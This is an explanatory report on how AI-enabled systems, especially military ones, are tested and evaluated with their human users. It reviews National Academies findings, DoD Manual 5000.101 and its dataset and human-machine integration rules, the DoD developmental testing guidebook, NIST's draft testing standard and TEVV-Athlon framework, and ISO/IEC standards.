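# Testing and evaluating AI-enabled systems with the people who use them, from design to retirement

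## What test and evaluation is, and what was found missing in 2023

Test and evaluation means finding out how a system behaves and judging what that behaviour means for a decision about it. Testers run the system under stated conditions and record what happens, and evaluators compare the record with stated criteria. Someone outside the test organisation usually then decides whether to accept, change or refuse the system, and also weighs cost, schedule and need. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish judging the data from deciding to field a system in this way.

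Engineers often add two more words and write TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains an example of each. A software provider seeks verification that its AI system matches the client's specification, while an organisation buying an AI system validates that the system meets its business needs. A product can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a hospital specifies software that finds 90% of fractures on X-rays and gets it, but the software takes four minutes per film and the emergency department needs an answer in one. Verification alone would not reveal that the specification was wrong.

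An AI-enabled system is a product or service in which at least one function depends on an AI model. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) sorts these systems into three categories by how much the user interacts with the AI. An "element" is an algorithm inside something larger, such as a target detector, whose output the user can at most accept or reject. An "independent system", such as a recommender system, has an interface and fixed ways of using it. In a "joint cognitive system", neither the person nor the machine can do the job alone, as with a pilot and an aircraft. The report describes this last category as the hardest to test, because the person is part of the system and mismatches between human and computer abilities are difficult to anticipate or simulate.

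### How the Air Force tests an aircraft

The Air Force set up its Test Center in 1951, partly to reduce the rate of aircraft mishaps, and has used the testing sequence that the National Academies committee describes for some 70 years. The sequence begins with a master plan, in which the programme office sets thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points.

Developmental testing comes next. Engineers test components, then subsystems, then the integrated hardware and software, to find faults and to check the aircraft against its technical specification and the contract. Operational testing follows, with representative crews flying under conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can carry out the mission. For a radar that must detect a fighter at 100 kilometres, developmental testers measure the detection distance, while operational testers check whether a tired crew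 with a busy radio finds the fighter in time to act on it. Testers call the detection distance a measure of performance, and a measure of whether the crew finds the fighter in time a measure of effectiveness.

The two phases traditionally do not overlap. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. An aircraft that passes both goes into service. The Air Force declares "initial operating capability" once an ordinary unit can use the aircraft effectively. It declares "full operational capability", often years later, once the aircraft can perform all its intended missions. Testing and development end with that second declaration.

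This works only if the aircraft that flies in year ten is, apart from declared modifications, the one that passed in year three, and if its faults are the kind that people can list. According to the National Academies committee, well-understood test phases and long use taught crews how hardware and software could fail, what a failure looked like from the cockpit, and what to do about it. The resulting list was never complete. The Air Force, for example, learned about poor cockpit design through bad experiences in Vietnam. But the entries remained accurate because the aircraft did not change.

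The committee concluded that processes with a clean break between developmental and operational testing "consequently fail" when applied to AI. It objected to that sequence, not to the basic principles of systems engineering, which it judged to apply to AI as much as to anything the Air Force has fielded.

### What learned behaviour changes

Even for ordinary software, testers don't try every input, because they can group inputs that the code treats alike. For example, an engineer who writes a rule that sounds an alarm below 500 feet can see from the rule that it splits all altitudes into two classes, and can test 499, 500 and 501 feet instead of thousands of altitudes. Richard and colleagues name the standard techniques: equivalence partitioning, which tests one representative from each class, and boundary value analysis, which concentrates on values at the edges of the classes.

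A trained model has no written rule for a tester to read. Developers feed it examples, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until its outputs match the right answers closely enough. The boundaries between its classes therefore depend on the examples used. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. The bigger problem is that testers cannot form groups of inputs that the model is sure to treat alike. It may label two photographs of the same truck differently, even though any person would put them in the same class. A passed test is therefore evidence about the photograph tested, and extending the result to another photograph requires a further argument.

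The National Academies committee accepted that most trained models of 2023 were fixed pieces of arithmetic, which did not learn by themselves in the field and whose weights combined in a predictable way. Their input data varies with sensor noise, bad weather and dropped signals, as it does for all sensing systems. According to the committee, many AI models differ from other sensing systems in that theory gives little help in predicting how they respond to this variation, and their failures tend to be brittle and counter-intuitive. The fixed-arithmetic description fits language models less well. Richard and colleagues note that repeated runs can differ substantially under settings that users expect to be deterministic.

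The data an AI system meets in use can differ appreciably from the data on which its developers trained and tested it. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study of how AI detects network intrusions and malicious software, calls this distributional shift, though domain shift is the more common term. Suppose a model identifies vehicles correctly in 95% of daylight pictures and 70% of pictures taken at dusk. On a test set that is nine-tenths daylight pictures and one-tenth dusk pictures, it scores 92.5%. If a unit that flies half its sorties at dusk then uses the model, the score falls to 82.5%, even though the software hasn't changed and the test was honest.

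Better data would help, up to a point. The National Academies committee distinguishes soundness, meaning that each example is legitimate, from completeness, meaning that the examples cover everything the system could encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve because rare events are difficult to collect and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. The committee therefore treated it as certain that any model in service would encounter unfamiliar conditions.

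The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new observations, and each retraining produces a new version that testers must evaluate. They must check that it handles the new conditions and, through regression testing, that it still does what the old version did. The National Academies committee gives two examples. MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted a civil aviation model to produce radar-like weather pictures for regions without radar, and had to tune and retrain it for different parts of the world. The laboratory's specialists were still involved after the system reached initial operating capability. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video, tested every update to its fielded models. How much testing an update needed depended on how much had changed, and later versions mostly needed less. Neither project had a point corresponding to full operational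 capability, after which testing could end.

Retesting after each new version assumes that someone knows when the system has changed. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps using tools and stored memory, can change their behaviour without a new version. Richard and colleagues give an invented example of a system that keeps a maritime picture up to date across watches. It passes its own past inferences to the relieving officer, mixed in with its observations, and those inferences shape what it does next. The old test results become out of date, but nothing prompts a retest because the configuration records show an unchanged system. The example comes from their review of 240 documented test practices, mostly from US, British and NATO sources, which identified eight assumptions behind established methods. These include the assumptions that testers can bound a system's behaviour, that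 repeated trials sample a stable process, that evidence stays current until someone declares a change, and that a human operator can supervise. The reviewers argue that agents strain all eight. They based this on the properties of agents and published descriptions of the methods, without running experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps.

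Users also make a system's performance hard to predict. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that operators "consistently surprise designers" even when the equipment contains no AI. An AI that is 95% reliable but whose errors people struggle to repair may, they note, perform worse in use than a 90% reliable one that works better with its user. Suppose each AI handles 100 cases. The first makes 5 errors, and if the user catches one, 4 get through. The second makes 10, and if the user catches eight, only 2 get through. This example leaves out cases where the user overrules a correct answer, which Helmer and colleagues complain testers often ignore. Only tests with people can show how many errors users catch, but for most systems a user trial gets tens of participants at best, whereas AI testing typically relies on enormous numbers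 of runs.

### What the committee found

The Department of Defense sponsored the National Academies study, which appeared on 7 September 2023. The news release for the report, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), names the co-chairs as May Casterline of NVIDIA and Thomas Longstaff of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The committee's three tasks were to compare the Air Force's test methods with those of industry, to consider how AI might be corrupted in operation or by cyberattack, and to recommend promising research. None of these tasks mentioned users, but the committee described the interface between people and systems as one of the "resounding themes" of its work and discussed it in section 2.4 of the report.

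The National Academies committee wanted testers and designers to consider human needs and limitations as early as possible. It had seen AI added to older systems as a "sidecar", and performance then plateaued, however impressive the AI was. Improving it further meant redesigning the whole system around the person and the machine together, as the Air Force had done with cockpits after Vietnam, but more extensively. Helmer and colleagues add that testing with people traditionally comes late in development, when changes are difficult to make.

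The National Academies committee then explains that AI brings new challenges for test programmes, which must deal with best-case outcomes, which may themselves be unexpected, and with unpredictable failures. Best-case outcomes can be a problem because a tester whose criteria describe an adequate result may have no way to score a surprisingly good one. In a later chapter, the committee warns that the military could discard systems with better-than-expected results because they miss some narrowly defined requirement. The committee's concerns about failure include domain shift, adversarial attacks (inputs or data that someone has manipulated to mislead the model), and the difficulty of explaining why a model did what it did.

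Two further items concern how people and machines divide the work. As people gain confidence in a machine, they may give it more of the job, so the workload shifts continuously. With sufficiently advanced systems, responsibilities could pass back and forth from moment to moment. A trial that fixes who does what tests only that arrangement, and users may have abandoned it six months later. The machine may also work faster than its operator is used to or comfortable with.

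The National Academies committee wrote that testing must deal with all these characteristics, "but there are presently no clear standards to address them." It was referring to the characteristics in the same paragraph: unexpected outcomes and unpredictable failures, the weaknesses behind them, the shifting division of work, and machine speed. The committee did not say that AI testing as a whole had no standards, and its statement does not cover early attention to human needs, which appears in the previous paragraph.

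The committee made a separate finding about human-systems integration, the engineering practice of designing a system around the abilities, limits, workload and training of its users. It found that the Department of the Air Force had not yet developed a "standard and repeatable process" for formulating and assessing measures of performance and effectiveness specific to human-systems integration (Finding 2-1). A project may well have had its own measures, but there was no agreed way of arriving at them that another project could repeat. The committee conceded that such measures are hard to devise, especially early on, when a new AI model often does worse than the system it is meant to replace.

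Conclusion 2-1 is that the success of human-AI systems depends on optimising the interface between people and AI. Developers must therefore formulate the measures during design, and testers must apply them throughout testing and after the system enters service. The measures should include users' trust and their "justified confidence", a term the committee preferred because people tend to treat trust as yes or no, while confidence builds up with a system's record and varies with the task. Recommendation 2-1 is that the department's leaders make human-systems integration a priority, emphasising the formulation and assessment of these measures from design to sustainment.

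All three statements are about the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, as it stood in 2023. It was at an early stage with AI, and the National Academies committee knew of no major acquisition programme there that had taken modern AI beyond prototypes and demonstrations. The committee did see rigorous testing, but each project had to devise its own approach and impose its own standards. It judged the department no further behind than most other government bodies. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which appeared a month later, contains a similar complaint about ad hoc testing among practitioners in general. These remarks suggest that the gap extended beyond the department, though the formal finding covers only the department. "Presently" means September 2023, and the Pentagon has issued more guidance since, including the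 Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

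## What the US military's test rules require

The Department of Defense issued three sets of documents on testing AI within 18 months of the National Academies report. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spread the use of AI through the department, published test frameworks in spring 2024. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued a manual in December 2024, the only one of the three that is binding. The developmental testing office issued a guidebook in February 2025.

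The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), usually called DoD Manual 5000.101, applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and every other part of the department. It covers operational testing and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how well a weapon destroys its target. The manual implements a more general rule, Instruction 5000.98. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, that instruction covers all systems the department obtains through its standard acquisition process and some it obtains in other ways.

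The manual is binding, but some of its provisions are stricter than others. Testers "must" evaluate the AI model as part of the whole system, including the people who work with it. Datasets "should" represent operational conditions. Tests of the model on its own "may" include listed activities such as tracking bias and instability. DOT&E can also approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list.

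### Four kinds of dataset

The manual's most concrete rules are about data. Suppose a contractor is building software that finds vehicles in drone pictures. Its developers train the model on a training dataset, which may contain real pictures, synthetic ones or both. Nobody may use this dataset to evaluate operational performance. The developers use a validation dataset from the same population to check how well the model is learning and to tune its hyperparameters, the settings that control the learning process. When training is complete, developers and testers assess the model's capabilities and limitations on a shared test dataset, so that both evaluate it consistently. Only the testers ever have access to the fourth dataset, the independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the other three.

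The fourth set is needed because the best score among many versions of a model tends to overstate that version's accuracy. Suppose the contractor tries 200 versions on a shared test set of 400 pictures, and every version would label 90% of pictures correctly in the long run. Chance alone spreads the scores, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would score about 94%. The contractor could report that figure in good faith, but the chosen version would label only about 90% of fresh pictures correctly. Versions of one model usually share many of their mistakes, which tends to make the overstatement smaller but doesn't remove it.

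The independent set also has to contain unfamiliar material. The Department of Defense manual calls for examples like the training data, new ones that show how the model performs as conditions change, and some allowance for erroneous inputs. It doesn't fix the proportions, which affect the score as they did with the daylight and dusk pictures. For example, a vehicle finder that must score 90% might be right on 96% of familiar pictures and 60% of unfamiliar ones. It would pass with 92.4% if a tenth of the set were unfamiliar, but fail with 81.6% if two-fifths were. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment, but each programme decides how much difference is enough.

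Programme managers must appoint a "trusted agent", together with the test organisations, to help develop and maintain the test data. The test strategy must describe how the independent set will be maintained, and under the manual it is expected to grow over time. Growth matters because the contractor can gradually learn what is in the set without seeing it, if testers run each retrained version against the same hidden pictures and tell the contractor which kinds it got wrong.

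### What testers must evaluate about users

Paragraph 3.3 of the Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to evaluate "human-machine integration" and lists eight items. The right-hand column below shows what a test team still has to decide.

| What testers must evaluate | What the manual leaves open |
|---|---|
| The tasks the system, including the person, is meant to do, and what might prevent success | Whether to test again when users change who does which task |
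| Usability, including the interface | Which measure of usability to use, and what score is good enough |
| Accuracy, unintended tasks, response time and workload | How to measure the load on the user, since "workload" here means how much work the system can handle |
| How far users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range | How to collect the predictions, and what to compare them with |
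| Whether confidence exists between user and system | Whether that confidence is justified |
| Whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm to the mission | Which faults to introduce, how often, and whether to warn the users |
| The instructions and resources that users receive | How to check what users have learned from them |
| How effective and suitable the human-machine team is | What baseline to compare the team with |

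Two test teams could both comply with the manual's item on prediction and get very different results from the same operators. Suppose one team pauses a simulation at intervals and asks operators what the system will do next, and they are right 85% of the time. If the system carries on with its current course in 80% of the pauses, an operator who always answered "carry on" would score 80% without understanding the system. A second team might ask only about moments when the system is about to change course, and get a figure of 40%.

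The item on unexpected behaviour allows even more variation. One team might warn 20 operators that something will go wrong in the next half hour, then introduce a fault and find that 18 notice it. Another might give 20 operators no warning, introduce the same fault once in an eight-hour shift, and find that 9 notice it and only 6 act in time. The first team could report 90% and the second 30%. The second trial is closer to what the item describes, because it measures reactions as well as recognition. But the manual doesn't require the first team to run that trial, and it sets no minimum score for passing.

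The manual is more exact about how to assess the model than about how to assess its users. It defines precision as the share of the model's positive reports that are correct, and recall as the share of actual positives that it finds. If there are 100 vehicles and the software reports 90, of which 81 are real, any tester would calculate a precision of 90% and a recall of 81%. The manual also names techniques for testing software, such as fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. For users, it calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" but leaves the choice of assessment to the testers.

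A universal pass mark would not suit the range of systems the manual covers, from missile defences to maintenance software. An operator who misses one fault in ten might be acceptable for maintenance software but disastrous for missile defence. Each programme's test strategy must therefore include its own plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. However, the manual lacks an agreed method for choosing a measure and a threshold, which would let another programme repeat the process or compare results. The National Academies committee had found the same gap in the Department of the Air Force.

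The manual's wording on confidence also falls short of the committee's request for "justified confidence", which depends on a system's record at a given task. An evaluator who reads the manual's item literally could record that confidence exists between a crew and an unreliable system, without checking whether it is justified.

The Department of Defense manual does set requirements on some of the committee's other concerns. Testers must document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment. Programme managers must set criteria for further testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or surroundings. Live fire tests must include adversarial attacks on the AI. The manual has much less on machine speed. Testers must measure how quickly the system responds to the user, but no item requires them to check whether the user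 can keep up with the system.

### Chatbots fall outside the manual

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers supply labelled examples, because test procedures were most mature for this type of AI. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for sequences of choices, without a known right answer for each one. Generative AI produces text, images or code. The Department of Defense committed to updating the manual when test procedures for the excluded types matured.

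The manual's boundary between covered and excluded systems is unclear. It requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, even though these are a characteristic failure of the generative models it excludes. It also doesn't explain what testers should do with a system that combines a supervised image detector, which is covered, with a language model, which isn't.

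These gaps matter more now than when the manual came out. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, previously offered Google's Gemini. The department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, and 3 million people can use them, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). More than 2 million people used the platform in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

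ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a set of official slides, describes every model on GenAI.mil as having passed rigorous security evaluations. Security evaluations cover matters such as whether data can leak or an attacker can get in, but they don't show whether a logistics officer will notice that a chatbot's summary of a 200-page maintenance document has left out a restriction.

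At this scale, even rare failures add up. If 2 million people each ask five questions a week, and one answer in a thousand contains an important error that the user misses, 10,000 errors go uncaught each week. That error rate is invented, and the real one could be far higher or lower. Measuring it would take the kind of user testing that paragraph 3.3 calls for, which the manual does not require for generative AI.

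Some test rules still apply to chatbots despite the exclusion. Instruction 5000.98 covers any that the department buys through its standard acquisition process, and DOT&E has a separate manual for software. The duties written for AI do not apply, including those on the withheld dataset and the eight items on users. The exclusion is defensible, because a general chatbot has no single mission against which to judge effectiveness, and a detailed rule written in 2024 might have entrenched bad methods. But the department went ahead with the chatbots without waiting for the procedures to mature.

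Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in their commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury. A language model was thus part of a combat operation, not just office work, while the department's binding manual on the operational testing of AI excluded language models.

### The guidebook and the human-systems framework

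The February 2025 guidebook is advice for government teams that test AI during design and building. In it, the Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI is a set of human-written rules, because the department considers these "just software" that ordinary software tests can cover.

The guidebook mainly recommends bringing testers in early, while developers are still refining the model and the military is still working out its "concept of employment", meaning how it will use the system. This departs from the sequence of separate phases that the National Academies committee criticised. The guidebook is part of a wider effort to turn developmental testing into a continuum, in which testers collect evidence and feed it into decisions throughout a system's life.

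The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has some property. An engineer might prove that a detector's output for a given picture stays the same if every pixel becomes up to 2% brighter. Such a proof covers more inputs than anyone could test one by one. It doesn't show that the output is correct or what the user will do with it, so the guidebook treats such proofs as a complement to physical testing.

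The Department of Defense guidebook lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas where early testing can avoid costly rework. Trust is calibrated when users rely on a system about as much as its performance in the current conditions warrants. Suppose 95% of a detector's reports are correct in clear weather and 60% in fog, but the crew accepts 90% of them in both. The crew's trust is about right in clear weather but much too high in fog. A questionnaire about how much the crew trusts the detector could easily miss this. Testers would have to record which reports the crew accepted in each kind of weather and compare them with what was really there.

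Human-machine teaming concerns the work that a person and a machine do together, which can fail even when each meets its own specification. Suppose an AI must hand a difficult radar track to its operator at least 10 seconds before a decision is due, and it does so 12 seconds before. The operator always reaches the right answer but needs 15 seconds to understand the situation. The AI would pass a test on its own, and so would the operator if the test had no time limit. Only a test of the handover would show that the decision comes three seconds late.

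The guidebook draws here on the CDAO's earlier work. In May 2024 the CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for testing the model, human-systems integration, the integrated system and its operational use. The human-systems framework, dated April 2024, sets out 13 concepts, and the guidebook includes a table of recommended actions on such concepts for teams writing a test strategy. These actions give test teams more help than the manual's list does, but programmes are not required to follow them.

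Neither the manual nor the guidebook fills the gap on generative AI. The Department of Defense left emerging issues in testing generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future releases of the guidebook. On the web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, its developmental testing office describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

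Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024, a month before the American manual appeared. Publications in this series put mandatory direction in Part 1 and guidance in Part 2. JSP 936 concentrates on governance and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI. It also builds on five ethical principles, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs. The American manual has five principles of its own, but it goes into more detail on test data and on what operational testers must examine.

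### Where the documents stood in late 2026

Manual 5000.101 had not changed by the summer of 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) keeps an official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which shows the manual with its original date and no amendments. The list has entries as late as 10 July 2026. It also includes a newer binding manual on developmental testing, the department's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), but none on the developmental testing of AI. The guidebook remained the main document on that subject.

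Practical methods may still come from guidebooks that DOT&E promised in answers to frequently asked questions. These would help put its manuals into practice and set clear expectations for test organisations. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no such guidebook for AI up to 8 April 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the log also omits the manuals.

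The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had recommended that the Pentagon change its rules on early testing and user feedback. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) records that in March 2026 the Pentagon planned a broader revision of its policies on weapons testing and systems engineering by the end of the year. The Air Force gave the same date for its own policy, while the Army expected to finish by the end of 2027. The recommendations concern weapon systems in general, so the Pentagon could carry out all of them and still leave generative AI outside Manual 5000.101. In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) added pressure for speed by issuing an AI strategy memorandum whose first heading is about "accelerating" military AI dominance.

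The status of the CDAO's frameworks is less clear. On 13 November 2026 the office became the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The announcement promised that existing programmes would continue but did not mention the test frameworks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have since urged the office to publish as much as the CDAO used to. The uncertainty also affects the binding rule, because Manual 5000.101 refers testers to a "responsible AI toolkit" that the CDAO managed.

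Staff shortages limit how far anyone can enforce these documents. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. DOT&E has also lost staff. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports a GAO finding that, because of workforce cuts, weapons reached troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. In August the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. It expects the cuts to its testing office to save money, but critics quoted by Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, warn of costly mistakes. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to learn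 whether programmes evaluate the eight items on users.

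## What civil standards and regulators require

Outside the military, rules on testing AI come from several bodies with different powers. NIST publishes guidance but cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards that are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Medical and aviation regulators can keep a product off the market, and they asked for evidence about users long before trained models became common in the products they approve.

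### NIST's outline for a testing standard

In July 2025 NIST published its outline for a standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The outline is the first step towards a "zero draft", a text that NIST develops with public comments and then gives to a standards body as a starting point. NIST plans to submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If SC 42 takes it up, its national members will negotiate the text, and NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. Any resulting standard will be voluntary.

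The outline begins with definitions that differ from the military ones. In the Pentagon's usage, testers collect data and evaluators judge what the data mean. NIST treats evaluation as the broad activity and testing as one method of doing it. A test must follow a specified, repeatable procedure and determine something measurable, such as a model's score on a fixed set of questions. An open-ended interview with ten nurses about why they ignore an alarm can be part of an evaluation, but it isn't a test. A buyer whose contract asks only for "testing" might therefore never get the interviews.

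According to NIST, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation that will use the system. The company that built the model understands it well but often doesn't know what resellers and customers will do with it. Customers know the job but lack the company's understanding of the model. For example, a company that sells speech recognition software to a court can measure how many words the software gets wrong, but only the court knows that its clerks correct the transcript during the hearing and that a wrong name matters more to them than a missing "um".

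The outline discusses users mainly as a source of complexity. A system that works well in one evaluation may perform differently when people interact with it in other ways. NIST suggests adapting methods from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, and warns of a trade-off between reliability (whether repeating a measurement gives the same result) and validity (whether it measures the right thing). It gives the example of user satisfaction. Testers could count how often users ask a chatbot to try again, which is easy to repeat, but some users may ask out of curiosity. Testers could instead survey users about their satisfaction directly, but the answers may depend on the wording and on the respondent's mood.

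NIST is more specific about what a report should contain. It says evaluators should explain what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, why they chose one objective over another, and how far the findings will hold as conditions change. Reporting this would improve many user trials, even without an agreed method. For example, if 27 of 30 users catch a planted error, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 98%. A reader who sees only the 90% could easily think the evidence is stronger than it is.

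The standard will not prescribe methods or technical details, because NIST considers the field too unsettled, but an appendix will list common methods with their strengths and weaknesses. NIST's caution makes sense for new systems, such as agents, whose behaviour testers are still learning to measure. It is less convincing for some tests of users. For example, testers can plant a known error and count how many people catch it in much the same way whether the error comes from an image detector or a language model.

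Progress has been slow. When NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, the testing standard was still an outline, although a companion text on documenting models and datasets had just become a full public draft. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, says the group is working to turn its outlines and the comments on them into concrete text.

### The TEVV-Athlon

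NIST released a separate draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a method for organisations to design their own assessments. The method is meant for everything from statistical models to language models and agents. The organisation tests the system using "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" that relate to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon.

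*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". A hospital considering software to draft discharge letters might go through them as follows.

The hospital first writes down that it needs to know whether the software saves doctors time without letting dangerous mistakes reach patients. Next it decides what to measure. One Block could cover the time doctors spend on each letter, and another the errors they miss. For an Event, the hospital could hold a session in which 20 doctors each check 10 drafts, two of which contain a wrong dose. The Tools could be a timer and a program that compares each doctor's final letter with a correct one.

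In the third stage the hospital runs the session. Suppose the doctors take four minutes per letter instead of their usual nine, and miss 6 of the 40 wrong doses, or 15%. When the hospital interprets these results, it has to consider that the true miss rate could well be higher. The doctors knew they were in a trial, which may have made them more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. Wrong doses were also far more common in the session than on a ward, and people tend to look harder for things they expect to find.

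NIST's framework helps the hospital reach this point but does not determine whether a 15% miss rate is acceptable. It also does not require the hospital to involve doctors. Another hospital could write down a narrower aim, run the software on 1,000 old cases and compare its letters with the originals. NIST would probably consider that assessment thin. According to Marks, the draft recommends several complementary approaches and testing in real-world conditions, and warns that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target (Goodhart's law). For example, a vendor that knows buyers will score its letters against old ones can train the software to copy the old style, including its omissions.

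Marks, who advises companies on governance and risk, thinks the framework is valuable partly because it has no standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He would rather managers asked what an evaluation was for, why the evaluators chose those measurements, and what they left out. This is a good argument for an organisation judging a system for its own use, but a weaker one for a buyer choosing between two vendors that each designed their own assessment, because one vendor's 15% and the other's 8% may come from errors of quite different difficulty.

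NIST has used human testers itself, in a pilot it reported in November 2025. The pilot combined red teaming (in which people try to make an application break its rules), field tests, and model testing with fixed prompts. Annotators also recorded whether a user could perceive the AI's output as confident, persuasive or "non-forthcoming". These records help identify outputs that might mislead people, but measuring how many people they mislead requires data on users' decisions.

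NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may come closer to covering joint performance, meaning how well people and AI do a task together. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that parts of the US government now use in place of AI. Uplift usually means how much better people do something with an AI than without it, so measuring it requires a comparison group without the AI. NIST asked for comments on 24 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

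### International standards on testing, quality and oversight

ISO and IEC standards go through numbered stages, and a document's stage affects how much a buyer can rely on it. A working group prepares a draft at stage 20, the national members comment and vote on it at stage 40, and it is published at stage 60. A "technical specification" needs less agreement than a full international standard and suits subjects that are still developing. In all of these documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the document, and "should" marks a recommendation.

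ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification published in November 2025, explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software testing standards to AI systems (ISO, 2025). Testers identify the risks from a system and from its development and maintenance, then choose testing practices and techniques that suit those risks.

The choice of tests then depends on which risks the testers write down. Suppose two hospitals buy the same software, which warns nurses that a patient may have sepsis. The first worries mainly that the software will miss cases, so it tests the software on 5,000 old patient records. The second worries that nurses will start ignoring the warnings because most are false alarms, so it runs simulated shifts with real nurses. Both chose their tests according to risk, but only the second will learn how its nurses respond to the warnings. Another part of the series, ISO/IEC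 DTS 42119-3, covers verification and validation analysis and was still a draft when the AI Standards Hub listed it.

The quality standard, ISO/IEC 25059, gives buyers and developers a shared vocabulary. ISO (2023) published the current edition in June 2023 and has marked it for revision. The standard extends a general model of software quality. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* explains that it changes the definition of functional correctness because systems that use machine learning do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. Some wrong answers are normal for an image detector, for example, so evaluators have to decide how many are acceptable for the job.

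*AS ISO/IEC 25059* (2024), Standards Australia's identical edition of the international standard, lists "user controllability" first in its contents among the product qualities it covers individually. User controllability is whether a user can intervene in the system's operation appropriately and in time. A warehouse manager could test it by asking 20 workers to stop a robot heading for a shelf and counting how many succeed before it hits. The standard names the quality being measured and lists others for checking that the requirements are complete, but the manager still has to decide whether 18 out of 20 is good enough.

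ISO lists a new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 as a draft international standard in the enquiry phase. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has a parallel text, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025). CEN closed its enquiry on 12 March 2026 and gives July 2027 as the publication date. A companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, is supposed to supply measures for these qualities. ISO's project to replace the 2024 version of that document is only at stage 20, the preparatory stage, so the revised measures may be published well after the revised vocabulary.

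Two other projects deal with people more directly. The draft ISO/IEC 42105 (ISO, 2025) offers guidance on human oversight, which it treats as people controlling and monitoring AI systems. The draft reached stage 40.20, when voting opens, on 24 November 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute. Germany's standards body, DIN, accepted public comments on it until 16 February 2026. Because the document is guidance, a company could follow it without meeting any fixed requirement.

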